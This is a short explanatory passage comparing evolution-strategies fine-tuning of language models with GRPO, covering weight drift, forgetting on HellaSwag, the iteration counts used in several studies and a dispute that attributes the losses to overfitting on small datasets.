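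The drift can damage other abilities. In Abdi and colleagues' Countdown run on the Qwen model, accuracy levelled off after about 200 iterations. By the end of training, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, had fallen about 10% from its peak, while GRPO's stayed stable. Qiu and colleagues trained on Countdown for 500 iterations. Hoy and colleagues found that 300 iterations gave the best score on a single task. When they trained on four tasks in a row, 300 iterations per task degraded performance on the earlier ones, so they used 100 per task.

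Ba and colleagues dispute that drift necessarily causes forgetting. Their ES models moved about 40 times as far in weight space as their GRPO models but mostly kept their scores on tasks outside the training set. Undoing roughly the smallest 78% of the weight changes in each model also had little effect on the trained task. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting on a small training set, which is plausible because Abdi and colleagues used only 200 examples. If they are right, the safe number of iterations depends on dataset size, and 500 iterations may do less harm on thousands of problems than on 200.
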